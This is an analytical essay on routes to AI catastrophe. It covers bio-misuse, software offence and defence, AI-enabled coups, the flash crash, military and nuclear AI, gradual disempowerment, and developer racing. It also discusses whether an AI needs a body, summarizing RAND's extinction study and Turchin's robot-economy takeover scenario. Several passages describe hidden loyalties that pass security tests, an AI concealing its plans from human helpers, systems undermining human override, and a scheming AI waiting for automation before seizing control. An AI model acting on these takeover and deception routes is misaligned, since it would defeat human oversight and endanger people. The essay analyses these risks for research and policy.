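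AI may also help experts more than beginners. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026) that AI could help researchers find genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, amplifying their expertise rather than replacing it. The number of people able to carry out an attack would then hardly change, but each successful attack could kill more people. The argument that AI gives more people access to dangerous capabilities doesn't cover this danger, and safeguards designed to stop novices may miss it.

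Materials are the easiest step for governments to control. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 synthetic DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a past pandemic virus. Early in 2026 he complained that no federal rule required American suppliers to screen orders. By November the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Screening can work even if someone has already obtained everything else from an AI model, but a buyer may look for a supplier in a country without such rules.

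The objection Amodei takes most seriously, though he says he rarely hears it, is that the people AI would help most may not want to use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people, and would require months of patience. He would bet that no attack happens immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he thinks the risk is serious over several years and millions of people, because even if the motive is extremely rare, only one person who has it needs to succeed.

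### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

AI also helps defenders, and in software their position can improve as both sides get better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) draws on a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when both sides invest more. It points out that a fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally good at finding them. The defender fixes any flaw it finds before the attacker can use it.

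| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws that only the attacker finds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because they uncover flaws faster than the defender can find them all. Once defensive tools become thorough, the attacker has almost nothing left to find. The dangerous period may therefore be the time before that, and a country could pass through it more safely if defenders got the best tools first.

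This hopeful result depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. In a competition held by the American military research agency DARPA, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code but patched only 61%, according to an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. In the invented program, if each side finds 99% of flaws but the defender fixes only 80% of those it finds, the attacker can expect about four usable flaws instead of 0.2. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this gap between finding and fixing flaws is normal in critical infrastructure. Some systems can't stop running for an update, and others use software whose maker has gone out of business. A large technology company could therefore become safer while a small water utility becomes easier to attack.

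Protecting people from a pathogen is slower than patching software, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to very large numbers of people while the pathogen spreads on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers in biology already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Defensive tools can also help attackers in both biology and software.

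Some defences work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. Amodei mentions protective equipment and cleaning indoor air with a form of ultraviolet light. Shah and colleagues suggest sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for any fragment whose quantity is growing exponentially. If infections doubled every five days, a response that began 30 days sooner would face one sixty-fourth as many cases. But officials would still have to trust the signal and act on it, and better AI analysis would not shorten political delays. Defenders are therefore in a better position in software, at least for organisations that can update their systems, than in biology, where preventing an attack still matters more than responding to one.

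### Misuse by people who already have power

Stopping terrorists usually means keeping dangerous abilities in few hands, which makes a second kind of misuse more likely. A president, general or AI company executive might use AI to seize a state and then keep it. Ambition or fear of losing office would be enough motive, without any apocalyptic aim. Amodei says he is probably substantially more worried about misuse to seize power than about destruction by individuals and small groups.

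Anyone who seizes a state today needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Suppose a leader needs 20 commanders and officials to carry out an illegal order, any one of whom could stop it by refusing. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. Replacing them with AI systems that always obey would raise it to 100%. Replacing the police with such systems would also help a dictator stay in power, since human police can switch sides.

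*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. In one, a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI workers loyal to him personally rather than to the law. His orders might look legitimate at first because the state had bought the systems openly. In another, the leaders of an AI project build a hidden loyalty into its systems. Military robots might then pass every security test and later take part in a coup, and AI systems that helped build their successors might pass the loyalty on to them. This would resemble scheming, except that the hidden goal would be to serve a person.

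Third, a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI systems that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Running many copies would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff without telling any outsider about the plan. They could build their power gradually until nobody could resist them, and there might be no obvious moment when the public recognised a coup.

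All three depend on AI systems more capable than today's, and the first two also require institutions to hand over physical power. Martin considers lasting global totalitarianism severe but not very plausible, because totalitarian states have been rare. But their rarity is less reassuring here because they all depended on human cooperation. AI could strengthen this check on leaders if developers trained every copy to refuse unlawful orders, because a leader could not replace a copy that refused with a more obedient one. But whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once.

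Rival AI systems might also prevent a takeover, though Amodei doubts they would be enough, because a leading group could use its AI to build a better successor and increase its lead. Even if several countries had equally good systems, each government could still use its system against its own citizens, who would have nothing comparable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable ones with several parties, and that governments buy systems for critical functions from more than one supplier. Developers could give a legislature or court access while still keeping dangerous biological abilities from the public. Bostrom's more drastic remedy for destructive technology, constant surveillance of the whole population, would be much harder to reconcile with preventing a coup.

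A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* connects such coups to misalignment. People attempting one would have to trust AI systems to take power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. The plotters would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped the systems if they turned out to have goals of their own.

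## Accidents, conflict and gradual loss of human influence

AI could contribute to some catastrophes even if nobody intended harm and the AI had no goals of its own. Automated systems could unexpectedly fail together, AI could push rival governments into a war that neither wanted, or people could hand over so much work and judgement to machines that they lost their influence over society. In the LEAP survey, infrastructure errors were among the most expected causes of a disaster with at least 50 deaths. It is much less clear how events of this kind could kill millions of people or permanently end human control.

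### Normal accidents and the flash crash

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in some technologies, however well people run them. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several failures interacted in a way nobody had anticipated. Perrow thought such accidents were likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled one, steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex, but its students can wait a week if a lecturer falls ill. Workers on a tightly coupled assembly line can see which machine has jammed. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because the design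 makes them inevitable, even if rare.

Extra safety devices don't always help. They add parts that can interact, they may make workers less careful, and they can tempt managers to run the system faster.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market plunged, shows how this can happen with software. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., the investment company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

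High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that this raised the volume and the program responded by selling more. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which is 9% of a volume of 30,000 a minute. If traders had then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 60,000, the program would have sold 5,400 in the next minute, even with no new buyers.

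Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. The Dow Jones dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. By 2:45, standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices soon rebounded almost as fast as they had fallen. According to the official summary, reprinted by TraderPlanet, the crash affected more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

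The flash crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern while prices fell. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators responsible for these markets, concluded in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that "there was no one culprit". Regulators took almost five months to reconstruct a few minutes of trading, and a blog post, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, criticized their report for offering impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. Even if the big sale mattered less than the regulators thought, Perrow's theory would predict that the cause would be hard to find.

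A similar failure could be far worse in a power or water system. Share prices can recover in minutes because nothing physical has broken, but a burnt-out transformer may take months to replace. The exchange could also stop trading for five seconds without hurting anyone, whereas switching off a power grid causes a blackout.

Shared AI models would add to the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. If ten regional grids each have a 1% chance of failing on a very hot day, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run the same model, and its only weakness is a flaw that very hot days expose 1% of the time, the chance is 1%.

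Even a disaster on this scale would probably not be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in widely separated places and very different circumstances, so anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why none of them could survive or adapt. The case that accidents could cause major harm and some global catastrophes is therefore much stronger than the case that they could end humanity.

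### When a malfunction is enough

An accident might also leave people unable to control an AI system at all. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control. People might create this state by giving a system more and more permissions to keep up with competitors, or a system might bypass its limits. The state could then persist without harm until something triggers a loss of control.

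The trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, in which a system stops working as intended although its goals are fine. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. When users asked what a certain very rare string of letters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". A similarly strange response to a rare sensor reading would be more serious in a system that controls a power grid.

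Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody could prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, so a society in a state of vulnerability should expect to lose control eventually. How soon depends on the yearly chance of a triggering malfunction, which they do not estimate. If that chance is 0.1%, the chance over a century is about 10%, while at 5% a year it is more than 99%.

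Stix and colleagues also distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes extinction. A pure malfunction seems more likely to cause the bounded kind, because a faulty system, unlike a power-seeking one, has no reason to resist repair. The exception is a malfunction that does irreversible damage before anyone can react. For this reason, they would keep AI out of direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

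### How AI could make war likelier or worse

Nuclear weapons are also the main reason for treating military AI as a catastrophic risk. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous weapons will reach it soon, given their cost and the number that armies could produce. They see much more danger in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can already kill on this scale, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by making their use more likely.

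AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the American missiles on his warning system were a false alarm. In an invented example, a warning system produces 20 false alarms in a century, and officers who have 20 minutes to think wrongly recommend a launch in 1% of these cases. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.2. If faster weapons and automated advice cut the time to three minutes and errors rise to 10%, the expected number is 2. AI could also make the sensors more accurate, and if that reduced the false alarms from 20 to 2, the expected number would return to 0.2. The overall effect of AI could therefore be to raise or lower nuclear risk.

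AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, as in the earlier example of a country that learns to track its rival's missile submarines. A rival that believes its submarines are exposed has the same reason to fire early whether or not the belief is true.

Fear of a rival's lead in AI could start a war before anyone has built the system they fear. A government that expects its rival's AI to make resistance hopeless within three years may prefer to fight now, despite terrible losses. The rival can promise restraint, but could break that promise once it had the advantage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues more generally that the expectation of advanced AI can itself disrupt society.

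Maas and colleagues also give reasons for caution about these fears. Many military applications are mundane, such as logistics and training, and armies tend to adopt new technology slowly, especially after embarrassing failures. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that once AI systems perform better than officers, a government that refuses to use them may look irresponsible. Operations would then become too complex for people to oversee, and an officer like Petrov might have no chance to disobey. The paper suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, since it is safer itself if enemy officers can still doubt an alarm. Checking compliance would be hard because a software update, which satellites could not detect, could turn an advisory system into one that acts alone.

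### A society that no longer needs people

People could also lose control outside the military, without a war or any other single disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. This dependence may matter even more than voting and consumer choice. AI could end it even if every AI system did what its user asked.

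In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Most people have money to spend because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with others. If AI could do almost every cognitive task more cheaply than people, most income would no longer go to workers.

People might still get richer for a while. In a hypothetical economy, people receive 80 of 100 units of income. If AI expands the economy to 1,000 units and their income doubles to 160, they can buy more than before but direct only 16% of spending, down from 80%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If automated industries also bid up the price of land tenfold, people with twice the income can afford only a fifth as much land. In the extreme case, called absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and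 energy even though the economy is very rich. Chin models the same route, in which displaced workers can no longer pay for what they need to survive.

States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil revenue and have less need to listen to the public. Ordinary cost-cutting could also remove the soldiers and police who would obstruct a coup, even if nobody planned to seize power.

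Culture has also depended on people, because ideas could spread only through human minds. An ideology that destroyed its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave similarly.

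Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to repair the economy, or a healthy culture to restrain the state, often moves the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. If it restricts AI-made propaganda to protect voters, it gains more control over what voters see. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the profit on lobbying against any limits.

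The argument that humans will gradually lose influence is mostly theoretical, and the share of American income that goes to labour has changed little in over a century. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so it is a weak guide to what would happen in a state that didn't need its people at all.

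Kulveit and colleagues recount a related scenario about industry, the "production web", which the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those respond faster too. Eventually the companies supply each other with everything they need, and they no longer have a reason to protect people as workers or customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds reasons why governments and public opinion might fail to stop the economy from running without humans.

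In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, possibly through pollution, resource exhaustion or war. This is one researcher's estimate. For the outcome to occur, people would have to lose influence, and automated industry would have to sustain itself and destroy what people need to live.

### Why developers cut safety work that they value

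Competition between AI developers makes most of these pathways more dangerous, including misuse and misalignment. For example, suppose two hypothetical companies, Alpha and Beta, are competing for a market worth 100. If both do full safety work, or both cut it, each can expect half the market. If only one cuts it, that company launches sooner and can expect 90. A catastrophe would cost each company 200. Its probability is 1% if both do full safety work, and each company that cuts it adds 5 percentage points. The table shows each company's expected result.

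| | Beta does full safety work | Beta cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha does full safety work | Alpha 48, Beta 48 | Alpha −2, Beta 78 |
| Alpha cuts it | Alpha 78, Beta −2 | Alpha 28, Beta 28 |

Alpha and Beta each gain 30 by cutting their safety work, whatever the other does. Both therefore cut it and end up with 28 each, instead of the 48 each would get if neither did. The chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 11%, and neither company takes into account the loss to the rest of the world.

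A penalty of more than 30 for cutting safety work would remove the incentive to do so, if someone could detect violations and enforce the penalty. Companies would also lose the incentive if they believed a catastrophe would cost each of them more than 800, because the added risk would then outweigh the extra sales. Racing is therefore most dangerous when developers underestimate the harm or expect others to bear it.

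The race does no direct harm in this example, which supports Grey and Segerie's view that racing amplifies other risks. A company in a hurry may overlook a model's misaligned goal, release the model with weak safeguards against terrorist use, or connect it to critical systems too early. Stix and colleagues expect users to face similar pressure and give AI systems more access over time, because those who are cautious will fall behind their competitors.

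### Whether people would correct the course

People often learn from accidents. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC, the American stock market regulator, was working with exchanges to limit how far a share's price could move before trading paused. This loosened the coupling between markets, the kind of repair Perrow's theory supports. Other researchers have studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that have avoided catastrophes in conditions where Perrow would expect them.

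This is good evidence that people can manage dangerous systems, but those organisations had years to practise with fairly stable equipment. Learning from accidents also requires a first accident that people survive and recognise. Gradual loss of influence might never produce one, because incomes and public services could improve while it happened.

Another objection is that people can vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses how to hold AI agents legally liable, argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. People could ban it from critical sectors, tie the growth of AI-run companies to their safety record, or tax those companies' assets and redistribute the money. Jedlička similarly complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that push society towards disaster without meaningful opposition, while real societies also produce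 protest movements and political conflict that can reverse a trend.

Kulveit and colleagues do list ways to resist, but they expect companies to evade costly rules and countries that adopt them to fall behind those that don't. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) adds that institutions such as property rights sustain cooperation only while the stronger side gains more from trade than from breaking the rules. But according to the paper, people would stay protected if the laws still bound AI systems after humans had lost their bargaining power. Voters could pass such laws now, while governments and companies still need people. Doing so later would be much harder, and Jedlička's criticism is most persuasive if opposition forms early.

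Trustworthy AI systems could also help people by warning them that they were losing influence, explaining complicated laws and negotiating on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests at machine speed.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that concern for people's welfare would make an AI adviser safe. A human override may interrupt whatever a system is trying to do. A system that has to protect people's welfare could reduce this risk without hurting anyone, by taking such good care of people that they lost the ability to use the override well. The paper compares the result to the mild government Tocqueville described, which keeps its citizens in permanent childhood. The argument applies to a system that treats interruption as something to avoid. Developers might avoid the problem by building a system that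 values people's ability to overrule it, though they would still have to get that goal right.

Even a perfect adviser would serve whoever controlled it, and good advice can't remove the pressure to compete. Alpha's adviser could explain the table above and still conclude that Alpha does better by cutting its safety work. The adviser might do more good by helping Alpha and Beta agree on inspections that both would trust.

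## Whether an AI needs a physical body to cause catastrophe

Most AI systems are programs in data centres, with no way to lift anything or stop someone from switching them off. Sienicki and Sienicki list "AI Has No Body" among the objections to catastrophe scenarios. This could mean that an AI needs a body to become generally capable, to kill people in large numbers, or to survive and keep power without human help. A body matters most for the last of these.

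### Learning about the world from text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. He compares their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in some 115 terabytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Yet the model can't pour water or climb stairs, as the child can. LeCun wants AI systems to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, so that they can predict the results of their actions. His argument supports the need for sensory data more than the need for a body, since a system can watch video without moving.

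Brookings, a policy research institute, reported in 2025 that many AI researchers shared his doubts about language models and did not expect AGI to come from predicting the next word. It also saw little sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, but later models have made that judgement out of date.

In *Claude plays robotics*, published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of several simulated robots and a real four-legged one. Claude Opus 4 had a combined score of 0.115, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389. On a good run, a chat model with no robotics training could write and download its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze.

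The models did much worse when they had to control a robot's movements directly. The best of them completed only 5.5% of the tasks with a robotic arm, and none got a humanoid robot to stand up after a fall. The researchers paused the simulation while the models were thinking. To balance a legged robot in real time, a model would have to make about 83 decisions a second, at least 200 times as many as it can now.

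These results support LeCun's view of balance and movement. They give less support to the idea that a system must master the physical world before it can do dangerous intellectual work, because models that can't make a robot stand up already write complex software.

### Acting through people and machines

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without a physical body. Political leaders rarely commit violence themselves, and an AI system could likewise act through people by persuading, paying or deceiving them. It could also act through software that already runs physical equipment.

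Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human skills, if about as numerous as people or more so, would endanger civilisation if they set out to disempower humanity, even if none of them was superintelligent. In *Cold Takes on AI*, an overview of his essays, he calls AI's ability to copy itself quickly crucial. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training took 10³⁰ operations over a year, and one copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second to work at a person's pace, the computers used for training could run about 300 million copies for the following year. The argument does not explain why such a population would want to disempower humanity.

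Many of these copies could do harm without a robot body. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities, notes that Amazon has deployed more than a million robotic units in its facilities, though most have limited autonomy. Berman and colleagues think a stationary arm controlled by a language model is already a plausible product, for example in a laboratory or a small factory. Software also controls power stations, pumps and trains, so a system with access to that software could do physical damage even if nobody built it as a robot.

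Working through people is risky for an AI because any of them might report it. If each of 100 helpers independently has a 2% chance of going to the police, the chance that none does is about 13%, and with 1,000 helpers it is practically zero. The risk is smaller if the helpers don't understand what they are helping with, but a plan that needs many people for a long time would still be hard to hide.

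### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, examines how much harm an AI could do by such means. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

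They examined three hazards that people often regard as existential.

| Hazard | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too widely dispersed |
| Pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Changing the climate | Not through ordinary warming, but possibly through much stronger gases | Production would have to be very large and escape international monitoring |

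The nuclear finding assumes that an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Even then, the explosions could not reach everyone, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. So some people would probably survive, although such a war would be a global catastrophe by any definition in use.

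For pathogens, Vermeer's central point is the size of the human population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would still leave about 8,000. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease can therefore kill almost everyone without causing extinction, because the last few people are likely to be the hardest to reach.

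The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after the people who supported it were gone

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of these four abilities would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but does not rule it out. Someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports that the study also considered lesser outcomes. An AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

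Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over a possible but highly uncertain catastrophe, since people would lose the benefits of AI. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would help whether or not the danger came from AI.

### What the extinction study leaves open

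The study gives good reasons to distrust any argument that goes straight from great intelligence to human extinction. It is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely. Three people looked for scenarios, and a much more capable system might find others. Carpenter and colleagues raised the same problem about catastrophes nobody has thought of. The RAND team also judged each hazard mainly by what it could do alone, but an attacker could combine several. For example, survivors of a pandemic would have a harder time if war had also destroyed their food supply.

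In the full report, the RAND team also assumes that an AI could not carry out the biological scenario until capable robots were widespread. But an AI that could hire or deceive people might not need the robots, at least until people realised what was happening.

Taking control would require much less than killing everyone, and permanent loss of control over humanity's future also counts as an existential catastrophe. Conquerors seldom have to kill most of a population to get control. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered almost at once. An AI that had taken control could spend centuries driving humanity extinct, by any method, so a remote community that survived the takeover would have no lasting protection.

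This argument makes extinction look easier, but it assumes that the AI could stay in control. German soldiers were already in the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and Dutch officials kept working under the occupation, which ended after five years. An AI would also need people or machines to carry out its orders, and would need them indefinitely. If it relied on people, they might eventually refuse.

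### Keeping the lights on without people

An AI that killed everyone would also lose the workers who keep its computers running. Alexey Turchin, a writer on existential risk, bases his argument on this in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Without robots, an AI could still kill everyone if it did not mind being destroyed as well, or rule the world if it kept people alive to work for it. But to kill everyone and then go on running the planet, it would need machines that could generate power, make chips and repair each other.

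Vermeer gives a reason to question Turchin's first alternative. He thinks an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed, because the initial disaster would leave survivors. If he is right, even an AI with no interest in its own future would need some machines that could keep running without human support, though not a whole economy.

In many older takeover stories, the AI doesn't need factories because it has advanced nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. Such machines could spread before anyone noticed and would not depend on human workers. Turchin points out that many people consider both nanotechnology and superintelligence unlikely, and the combination even less likely. He therefore describes a world with neither, in which an AI secretly gains power in one country by working through human politicians, builds a robot economy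 there, and only then attacks the rest of humanity.

The AI would be most vulnerable while it was building the robots. According to Turchin, the robot economy would have to become about as large as the world economy, and other countries could discover and attack it before it was finished. He suggests the work might take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty.

One year looks far too short at the growth rates other researchers expect. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Damon Binder estimated from tables of what each industry buys from the others that an economy could double in roughly a year if labour were free, even under conservative assumptions. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), similarly estimate that fully automated factories could build copies of themselves about once a year with today's physical technology.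 They expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises output.

A robot economy that started with 1% of world output and doubled every year would take almost seven years to match the rest of the world, even if everyone else's economy stood still. That would be far faster than the world economy normally grows, since it takes decades to double, but it would be a long time to hide mines, power plants and factories from satellites and trading partners.

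The AI might not have to hide anything if people built the robots themselves. Companies would have good commercial reasons to automate mines, power plants and chip factories, and a scheming system could wait until they had. Among the few alternatives to nanotechnology, Turchin himself mentions a takeover in a world where every household owns a robot. The difficulty of keeping the project secret is a strong objection to his version with a single hidden country, but it hardly matters if people have already chosen to automate.

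### How far robots are from replacing people

Today's robots could not run such an economy. Rivière and Denain found that, as of early 2026, robots delivered food in several cities, moved goods around warehouses and inspected remote infrastructure with high reliability. They were much worse at handling and assembling objects. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. In the demonstration closest to furniture assembly, the robot held the planks while a person drove all the screws.

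Robots struggle mainly with what Rivière and Denain call transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Warehouse robots need little of this ability because the warehouse can adapt its layout to them. Repairing power lines after a storm or replacing a broken machine in a chip factory would require a lot of it. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, though working 20 hours a day can make up for some of that.

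Other assessments from around the same time are similar. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index found humanoid robots failing roughly 88% of household tasks. The index itself (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. Even at an industry summit meant to promote humanoid robots, Fortune (2025) found widespread doubt that truly humanlike ones would catch on soon.

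A breakthrough in software would not immediately remove these limits, because factories would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, though output had been doubling every six months. They imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and demand soars. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Manufacturers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb.

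Under these assumptions, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The billions of people who do physical work would still far outnumber them. The estimates assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they don't include any speedup from robots helping build more robots, so output could rise faster with advanced AI. Better management couldn't remove every delay, since machines take time to arrive and concrete takes time to set.

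### Robots as weapons and as consumer products

A robot can become dangerous long before it can maintain a chip factory. A flying drone mainly has to navigate, which robots do well, and does not need hands. Maas and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons would soon kill a million people, partly because an army would need so many of them. Production figures weaken that reason. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16 million drones of all kinds were made worldwide in 2025. After the war in Ukraine drove up demand, manufacturers that had started in small workshops raised output of one type, small drones that a pilot flies by video link, to more than two million a year. If demand surged, total drone output could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030.

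Most drones are not weapons, and many military ones still have a human pilot. Autonomy could remove the need for a pilot and make drones harder to jam. If an army used 10 million drones and one in ten killed someone, a million people would die. But drones, unlike pathogens, don't spread on their own, and defenders could shoot them down, cut off supplies of parts or attack the factories. Autonomous weapons are therefore a plausible route to mass killing in a war between large industrial powers, but a much less plausible one to extinction.

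Civilian robots could also cause harm. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and Barez, 2025) examines AI systems that can learn and act in the physical world, and groups their risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones, including injuries from malicious use, mass surveillance and disruption of the economy. A household robot with a camera could spy on its owner, and someone who took control of it could use it to physically hurt them. A chatbot would need a microphone or camera to spy on the owner, and could not easily be used to physically hurt them.

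After reviewing policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, Perlo and colleagues conclude that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars don't cover the full range of these risks. Unlike a factory robot, which usually repeats a known task behind a barrier, a general-purpose robot might learn new tasks in someone's kitchen. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability rules, and preparation for large economic effects.

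Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that the main danger is the delay between new robots and the rules for them. In February 2026, a technical committee under China's industry ministry released a system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Standards and certification would mostly prevent injuries and other harms much smaller than a catastrophe. They could also reduce larger risks if they required manufacturers to secure robots against remote takeover, because one flaw in a popular model might give an attacker control of millions of robots at once.

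### Which pathways depend on a body

Misuse depends least on an AI having a body, because the person who wants to do harm can do the physical work. But an automated laboratory could supply the practical skill that a would-be attacker lacks. Laboratories that accept remote orders would then have to screen customers' requests, much as DNA suppliers can screen orders.

Robots would be even more useful to a leader who wants to seize a state. Without them, the leader would still need soldiers and police to disperse crowds and guard prisons.

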